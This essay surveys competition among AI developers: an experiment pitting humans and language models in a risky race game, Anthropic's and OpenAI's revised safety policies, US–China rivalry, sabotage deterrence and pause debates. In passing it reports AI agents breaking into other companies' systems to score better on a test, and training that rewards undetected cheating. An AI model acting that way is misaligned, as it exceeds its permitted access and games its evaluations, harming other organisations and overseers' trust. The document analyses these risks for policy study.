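A more basic limit is that every player had a rival and the competition was equally strong in all three versions, so the experiment shows how people behave in a race, but not whether they would have been more careful outside one. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier experiments on contests that provide more direct evidence on that question. People in those experiments often took larger risks when the winner received more of the prize or when they were unlikely to win, though the results depended on the details of the contest.

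### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) had seven language models play the game, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

People also varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, whereas every one of Claude Opus 5's games fit one of two patterns, both of which began with both sides choosing Safe. Claude Opus 5 was also far more sensitive to the risk than people were. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people hardly distinguished between 60% and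 90%.

The rival's last move best predicted the choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16%, 27% and 22%, and GPT-5.4-nano's was 84%, 87% and 84%, so adding rivals did not steadily make either model less careful. However, the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is not a clean test of the theories about how many competitors are too many.

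Instructions mattered more than any of this. Changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, differences in measured risk preference had almost no effect.

Some of the models' choices may have been mistakes. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. They did not test the seven main models this way, so it is unclear how many of those models' unsafe choices were deliberate gambles. Still, all seven faced the same incentives, yet their results ranged from 17% to 83%, so the incentives alone did not determine how careless each model was.

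### What a game can say about companies

The players had about twenty minutes, a few pounds at stake and an anonymous opponent they could not talk to. A developer has a board, employees who may resign, regulators, and a reputation that outlasts any single model. The players also knew the exact risk they were running, while developers disagree widely about theirs. And a setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had no part in the decision. It is hard to say whether these differences make developers more or less careful than the players overall. Reputation should make them more careful, but the ability to impose risk on others should make them less so.

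The rules also assume that unsafe development is faster. The game therefore cannot settle how much, if at all, safety work slows a real developer, which is one of the main things people disagree about.

The experiment can show whether people behave as the theory expects. The accompanying model predicts 99% unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, when selection strongly favours the strategies that earn most. People's behaviour changed far less as the risk rose. Several formal models of AI races have similar thresholds, above which rivals suddenly start to hold back. If companies behave at all like these players, greater danger may change their behaviour much less than those models predict.

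### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models until its safety measures made the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause by itself if necessary.

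On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that contains no such commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against model theft by governments is now on the second list. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

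Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in its announcement. It said that its tests had been much less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. It added that politicians had become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. But executives were clearly thinking about competitors too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

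However, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was mainly about fixing design flaws. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop development if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the next danger thresholds. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before the change, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted at the time that this conclusion required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

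Karnofsky's account suggests that competition could reduce safety in a way the formal models leave out. A company may keep its rule but persuade itself that the rule does not yet apply. A company with no rivals would face some of the same pressure, though, because it would also lose revenue if it stopped.

The policy's wording changed more than Anthropic's practice did. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. At first, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent protections.

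Both policies therefore depend on what rivals do, but they start differently. Under the old one, Anthropic would start with strong future safeguards and relax them if others did not adopt similar ones. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters when everyone is waiting for everyone else. In the simulated race, two players who copy each other stay safe throughout if both begin with Safe, but never become safe if both begin with Unsafe.

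Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept. They liked the new requirement that Anthropic report on its models' risks every three to six months, though the company still mostly grades itself. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company is.

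### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

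These conditions are fairly demanding, and OpenAI must announce any change, so it could not properly use the clause in secret. But the minimum level of safeguards still depends on the least careful developer. If a rival had almost none, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still be more protective.

Under a less noticed part of the same document, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A rival's carelessness could therefore make a release look more acceptable, and OpenAI would not have to invoke the clause or tell anyone.

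The two companies' documents are good evidence that competition affects what developers will promise. They are weaker evidence about what developers do, since neither document shows that a company released a model with worse protections because of a rival.

### Less time for testing

Reports about testing are more direct evidence of company conduct, but they are second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from May 2025, cites a Financial Times report that testing had shrunk from months to days. The post also says that Google had published a safety report weeks late.

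Testing can be shorter without being worse. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on automated tests for every model it covers and on slower expert studies where these seem necessary. Automation might let a company do the same work in a few days, or it might replace a careful study with a superficial one, and we can't tell which from the number of days alone.

It is hard to judge how careful an AI company is from how often it tests its models, because less frequent tests could well be safer if they are better. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its rules to allow six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, since the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work. At the same time, it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

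### When developers have held back

Developers have also shown restraint. In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and it waited nine months to release the full one. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT appeared that November, and Claude followed in March 2023, so Anthropic may have lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot by waiting.

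In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed what its unreleased model Claude Mythos could do. According to Axios, the model had found and exploited flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. After its agents broke into other companies' systems that summer, OpenAI paused some of its training.

A company can also release a model but restrict what it will do. In May 2025, Anthropic began running filters alongside some models to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters take computing power and sometimes block legitimate customers, and Karnofsky says that getting them to work took help from teams across the company. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without its policy, though he is unsure that it was worth so much effort. The company also paid for a randomised trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology.

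Companies can evidently copy each other's caution as well as their haste. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first version, and some companies added similar filters.

However, most of this caution didn't require great sacrifice. Anthropic describes the cost of its 2025 safeguards as reasonable and warns that the next level may be different. The formal models predict trouble when caution means losing to a close rival, and apart from the first Claude, these cases hardly test that prediction.

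### The comparison nobody can make

An ideal test of how competition affects safety would compare the same company with and without rivals over the same period. The closest substitute is to compare a company's conduct at different times, as its competition changes. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for nine months when it had few competitors. After it had several, it reportedly spent only days testing much stronger models.

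But more than competition changed in those six years. OpenAI had no large business in 2019, and by 2025 it had hundreds of millions of users. Even a monopolist with expensive chips and waiting customers would want to release its next model soon. OpenAI had also learned that GPT-2 did little harm, which might reasonably have made it less anxious about later models. At Anthropic, Karnofsky does not think today's systems pose a high risk of catastrophe, and people who believe that would accept fewer precautions even if they had no rivals.

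Companies' statements about their motives are weak evidence, because a company that wants to move fast for the money has an obvious reason to blame its competitors. The employees who signed the pacing statement are more credible, because they were asking for limits that would bind their own employers. Axios reports that they cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no developer could slow down alone. But they chose to sign, and their colleagues may see things differently.

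Researchers could get better evidence if developers published the dates and staffing of their safety tests. They could then check whether testing gets shorter just after a rival releases a strong model. A rival's release does not make a company's own model safer, so a sudden drop in testing time would be hard to explain without competition. An experiment could also include players who have no rival and win the prize by reaching a fixed target.

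Anthropic's new policy may eventually provide a test of its claim that rivals had stopped it from promising to pause. The company promises that if it builds a sufficiently powerful model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. Delaying in that situation would support the claim, while carrying on would make it look much weaker. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead, so it could avoid the test by concluding that a competitor is close behind.

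## The argument that a rival country would win

A single American law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their domestic competitors at once, so their fear of losing to one another is no objection to a national speed limit. Opponents of such a limit usually point to a rival that it would not bind. Their argument goes like this:

1. The country that controls the most powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage over every other country.
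2. China will build such AI whether or not the United States slows down.
3. Domination by an authoritarian China would be worse than the extra risk of going fast.
4. The United States therefore must not slow down.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according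 to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). The argument also appeals to Democrats. Schumer has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

Aschenbrenner draws a different conclusion from Bessent's. He wants the United States to move fast now and build a large lead, partly so that it can "cash in" some of that lead later by slowing down to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal in his argument.

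### Whether there is a finish line

The AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which ended when Americans walked on the Moon. The law professors Arbel and Tokson reply that a contest over AI has no such end. Military technology has usually spread to every country able to make it. To win for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They argue that officials should say so openly if that is the plan.

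They also think that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A government could also steal the model itself.

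Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, in which a few countries or companies have stayed ahead for decades. They attribute these leads to factories, huge investments and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

Even a lasting lead might be too small to matter. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with imagined numbered levels of AI progress. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. On this view, a country gains nothing just by reaching a particular level first.

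The best reply to all this is that a small lead could grow quickly if AI systems did the research needed to improve AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this growth, and they note that China is strong in electricity. But they were writing in May 2026, and by September Amodei thought the process had started. A three-month lead would put a country about 19% ahead if AI capability, on some suitable measure, doubled every year, and ahead by a factor of eight if it doubled every month.

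A lead in AI could be decisive, but only for a country that still controlled its AI. Such a lead is most plausible if AI improves quickly, but faster improvement also leaves less time to check whether the systems still obey. It therefore also makes it more likely that no country will hold the advantage.

### What China is trying to do

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found nothing in China's official rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources to suggest that it was racing to superintelligence. He concluded that the story of such a race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung largely agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They point out that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which benefit from the policies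 the story supports.

China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its AI Plus policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI, with a target of over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Some Chinese companies have aims closer to those of OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence.

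There are two reasons to be cautious about the reassuring evidence. First, governments can hide what they are doing, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Second, if Chinese companies stay a few months behind the American frontier, they will reach superintelligence soon after the Americans do, whatever Beijing intends.

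Rendall and colleagues also say that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls that the nuclear arms race had. This is becoming less true. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, though the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

The argument for speed depends more on what China would do if the United States slowed down than on what it is doing now. Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy, and Beijing would have less reason to fear American domination. But Beijing would also have a better chance of taking the lead, and might decide to try. Arbel and Tokson stress the effect of copying, writing that faster American development brings comparable Chinese systems sooner. But copying would also help China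 catch up with the United States if it slowed down. Whether China could then keep advancing depends on how well its companies can innovate without a leader to follow, which they have not yet had to show at the frontier.

### How far behind China is

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity.

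Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Both estimates leave out unreleased models, and American developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. Distillation may also make a follower look better on standard tests than it is at unfamiliar work. The real American lead could therefore be larger than three months. But China may also have closed or secret models that are better than the ones it gives away.

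The gap between two countries' models also doesn't measure how much work each country can do with them. A country with ten times the compute can run many more copies of a model, and use them to do research, run factories or search for flaws in software. A country with a slightly weaker model might make better military use of it. To judge which country was more powerful, we would need to know about chips, electricity and adoption, as well as test scores.

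If the lead is roughly three months, though, that is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. The leader could stop for only about three months before a rival moving at a steady pace caught up, and Amodei wants an extra year or two. To slow down for that long, the United States would need either to get China's cooperation or to slow China down.

### What chip controls add

The United States has tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips. These controls can preserve a lead even when ideas leak, because a stolen algorithm still needs hardware to run on. They also affect companies that American safety laws could not bind.

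The controls have been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Chinese developers could also rent chips in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

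If chip controls halved the pace of Chinese progress, the United States could halve its own pace and keep its lead. The controls therefore weaken the argument that America must not slow down, though many of their supporters also make that argument. Controls that work give developers time for safety research, but developers would still have to choose to use it that way.

The controls also have drawbacks. A shortage of chips encourages Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which they can combine with more hardware when they get it. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and they make American appeals for joint restraint look self-serving. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report in China's state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China.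 State media are not a reliable guide to what Chinese leaders privately believe, but if the leaders do share this view, it will be hard to persuade them to agree to a joint slowdown.

### Whether losing would be worse than going fast

Hegseth's statement is a comparison of two risks, and it could be right or wrong depending on their sizes. Suppose slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe by *a* percentage points and raises the chance of Chinese domination by *b* points. If domination is *v* times as bad as catastrophe, the United States should slow down when

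*a* > *v* × *b*

For example, if slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points but raises the risk of Chinese domination by 20, slowing down is worthwhile only if domination is less than a quarter as bad as catastrophe. If chip controls or an agreement reduce that 20-point increase to 5, slowing down is worthwhile whenever domination is less bad than catastrophe. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who fear the same two outcomes can disagree about speed.

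People who argue for racing tend to assume that *b* is large and *a* is small. They may be right to fear a totalitarian state with superintelligence, which could watch and manipulate its population so well that nobody could ever overthrow it. But Chinese superintelligence would lead to such a state only if the Chinese government controlled it. If the government did not, the result would be the same catastrophe as if the United States failed to control its own. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

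*Against racing to AGI*, which two of the same authors wrote earlier, argues that *a* is larger than advocates of racing think, because misalignment is only one of the dangers. It also lists deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that society cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that individually do what people want. Solving alignment would not by itself remove any of these four. Dealing with them requires laws, negotiations between governments and changes in institutions, most of which AI can't speed up as easily as programming. A race leaves less time for this work and gives developers a reason to keep secrets from the public.

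### Why the race may defeat its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions that make winning a race to superintelligence attractive also make war more likely. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, and governments know this, then a government that saw its rival about to succeed would have a strong reason to attack first. They also think a race would increase the risk of losing control of the AI, and that even a successful American project would put enough power in a few hands to endanger democracy.

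Rendall and colleagues worry about similar dangers: the United States could lose a race that it had provoked, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of AI altogether. They acknowledge reasons to doubt that the race would lead to war. Politicians might not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, and attacking a data centre would be extraordinarily risky because both countries have nuclear weapons. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict to start.

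AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if no one intends to start one. If AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, that country might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so keep its weapons ready to fire at the first warning. Its leaders would then have less time to check whether a warning was false. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would keep these weapons hidden even from a superintelligence. If he is right, this danger is smaller, and winning the AI race would bring less of a military advantage.

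*Against racing to AGI* presents its case in four payoff tables, starting from the prisoner's dilemma. Each later table changes one number. Here they are together, with higher numbers for better outcomes:

| What the table assumes | Neither races | One races alone (racer, other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 each | 4, 0 | 2 each |
| A race is more dangerous than that | 3 each | 4, 0 | 1 each |
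| Winning may not bring domination | 3 each | 3, 0 | 1 each |
| Countries can gain from cooperation | 5 each | 3, 0 | 1 each |

The extra danger in the second row makes a race worse for everybody but doesn't change what either country should do. Racing still earns 4 instead of 3 against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. When winning is worth only 3, a country that is certain its rival will hold off has no reason to race, but the slightest doubt gives it one. Only the last row is a stag hunt. With those numbers, a country should hold off if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

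The paper warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, and its conclusion depends mostly on how the outcomes are ranked. The conclusion therefore relies heavily on the claim that cooperation itself would bring large gains. An advocate of racing can accept everything the paper says about danger and still reject that claim. But the tables also leave the value of being the only side to race unchanged as the danger rises. In the formal models that count the harm to the winner, enough danger produces a stag hunt without any special gains from cooperation.

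*Against racing to AGI* argues that no country is certain to race whatever others do. Countries can influence each other's choices, and treating a race as inevitable may help to start one. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country might also prevent its rival from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage the attempt. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if one country tried to build a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spies or hidden cyberattacks, then move on to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Expecting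 this, no government would make the attempt.

If the threat worked, it would answer much of the argument from China. The United States could slow down without giving China a free run at domination. However, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney gave their 2025 reply the title *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and *Against racing to AGI* explains several ways it might fail:

- Cyberattacks may not do enough damage, especially if AI systems help to repair the flaws that attackers use. Missiles would then be the only threat left.
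- Better algorithms and chips would gradually make huge data centres less necessary. Sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably could not prevent it for ever.
- Governments would have to agree roughly on which projects would provoke an attack. Nuclear weapons are easier to count than AI capabilities, which also keep changing.
- Each country would want AI systems that were good at defeating its rival, which might encourage developers to train them to seek power.

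If a country misjudged what was happening inside one data centre, it could launch a missile strike that led to nuclear war. The plan is safest if sabotage is easy, secret and precise, and most dangerous if bombing is the only credible option.

Critics of racing need to be consistent about whether governments would attack a rival's AI project. If governments are willing to, a race could lead to war, but threats of sabotage might also prevent the race. If they are not, preventive war is less likely, but deterrence fails. Willingness to attack makes deterrence more effective but also makes mistakes more dangerous. Temporary deterrence might still be useful if governments used the time to negotiate.

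### Races against a misjudged rival

People who want a national effort to build AGI often cite the Manhattan Project as a model, but it also shows the danger of misjudging an opponent. The United States began the project largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1942, German leaders decided against a full-scale effort. The Americans did not know this, so it was reasonable for them to start.

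The project became harder to justify after November 1944, when an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left soon afterwards, but almost all of his colleagues carried on. They tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States then used the weapon against Japan. By then the project had other purposes and its own momentum. The American monopoly lasted only until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb built with the help of spies.

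In the late 1950s, the United States made a similar mistake about missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four. The United States was already ahead, yet it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

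Governments also underestimate their rivals. Shortly before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date was 1953. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many Americans who had assumed that China was further behind. History therefore doesn't show that fears about China are exaggerated, but it does suggest that good intelligence about a rival is very valuable and that a government should decide in advance what evidence would make it stop racing. An unnecessary race to superintelligence could kill everyone, whereas an unnecessary missile programme wasted money and increased the danger of war.

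### Talks between the United States and China

A week after his remark about there being no day after tomorrow, Bessent was open to discussing shared AI risks with China, according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). On 20 September he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out made agreement easier but avoided the dispute most closely connected to how fast Chinese AI advances.

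Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. According to a Chinese summary of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The two countries agreed to hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits, with the next due in November, and to set up a channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

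The White House calls the exchanges the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The American name therefore does not mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss AI that far exceeds human abilities, or whether to build it.

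The American position was also unsettled. On 2 October, The Star ran a story headlined *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* (2026). By November, Bessent was again promoting cooperation, though he told an audience in New York that "our interests will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the cooperation he had in mind included no commitment to slow down.

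Many practical details were still missing on 17 November, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it would not make either country less afraid of coming second.

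Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan, who study Chinese technology policy, think neither country is ready to slow down but that the two have plenty to discuss. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) was written before the September summit, and the agreements since then fit its description. Even modest cooperation on testing would give each government better information about what the other is building. The Americans lacked such information when they raced against Germany and when they believed in the missile gap.

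## Whether extra time would make AI safer

An agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow down would provide more time, but that time would reduce risk only if something useful happened during it. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore has to say what they would do with the extra time, which Amodei says was always the question about a pause.

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought there was no good answer. The AI researcher Nora Belrose went further in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), which became the classic statement of the case that a pause would make catastrophe more likely.

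### Research without new models

Belrose started from the fact that nobody gets a complex system right the first time. Engineers build something, watch it fail and correct it. She argued that a ban on stronger models would break this cycle by restricting alignment researchers to GPT-4, which she thought people could already align fairly well. Users could still trick it into saying harmful things, but she did not count that as misalignment, because a loyal human assistant can be fooled too.

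Belrose also argues that the alignment field has in effect already been through a long pause, because researchers had no general-purpose system to study until OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. They spent that time mostly on theory and philosophical argument, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led that work, has since said that its efforts failed. She adds that alignment and capabilities are hard to separate, since training on human feedback made language models both better behaved and more useful.

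The history is good evidence that theory alone achieves little, but it compares having no models with having some. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, then only a few months old. They would have had more to learn from it unless its good behaviour was genuine and would carry over to stronger models. One commenter on the essay doubted that researchers could tell whether a model would behave well anywhere or had learned to do so only in its training environment. Belrose agreed that the question was how well good behaviour generalises, and thought the evidence from language models was encouraging.

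Her optimism came partly from how training works. Developers can read and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Training shifts those numbers in whatever direction improves the score, so she expected it to remove a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan wouldn't raise the score. But training also strengthens anything that raises the score, including undetected cheating. This weakness matters more now that agents have broken into other companies' systems to do better on a test.

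### What piles up during a pause

An "overhang" is progress that builds up unused during a pause and arrives all at once when the pause ends. Suppose that each year developers double their compute and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result. The effective compute behind the strongest model then grows by a factor of 4 in one year and 16 in two. Now suppose nobody may train a stronger model for two years.

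| What continues during the pause | Jump when it ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither chips nor methods | None | 2 years |
| Only one of them | 4-fold | 1 year |
| Both | 16-fold | None |

If a share *f* of normal progress continues out of sight during a pause of *T* years, the pause ends with a jump worth *fT* years of progress and delays AI permanently by (1 − *f*)*T* years. In the last row of the table, the pause achieves nothing, because safety researchers would have had the same two years without it, with stronger models to study during that time.

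Belrose thinks that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability. When each generation of AI is only modestly stronger than the last, people can use well-tested older systems to help align the new one. After a jump, the new system may be far ahead of anything that could help check it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises the 2023 debate, similarly argues that gradual progress lets people find and fix faults while AI is still relatively simple.

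Belrose's own figures suggest that better chips are a problem mainly for long pauses. She expects the computing power that a dollar buys to double every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. At that rate, it would buy only 15% more after a six-month pause and 74% more after a two-year pause. However, developers also buy more chips every year. If their total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, they would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause, provided that investors kept paying for it.

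New ideas are harder to restrict than chips. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that gave it confidence in scaling up reasoning models such as o1. Developers make these models by further training one that has already learned to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, so a ban on larger pretraining runs would not by itself have prevented that work.

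Two estimates from late 2026 suggest how much progress would continue if developers paused only pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models built on pretrained models that predicted text equally well. Their capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models, or to a world where a cap on pretraining pushed everyone to concentrate on other methods.

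The other estimate is from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind some of Gan's inputs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a model's estimate that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Even allowing for that, the estimate implies that well over four-fifths of normal progress would continue during the six weeks.

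The overhang argument is strong against a pause that covers only pretraining. It is much weaker against a rule that also limits the compute developers may spend on research, because fewer unused improvements would build up during the pause. Governments could also lift a pause in stages, so that no step was larger than usual. Belrose doubts they would manage this, since countries outside the pause would be catching up and governments would face political pressure to end it quickly.

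### Who would obey

Belrose's other objection is that the careful would stop and the careless would not. If only some Western countries paused, she expects that:

- illegal laboratories would rent chips in countries without a pause;
- the researchers who worry least about safety would join companies in those countries, perhaps without leaving home;
- governments outside the pause would spend more on AI while they had a chance to get ahead; and
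- legal companies would look for loopholes, such as models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that use them more efficiently.

She also thinks safety researchers might need official approval for their experiments, which would slow the work the pause was meant to help.

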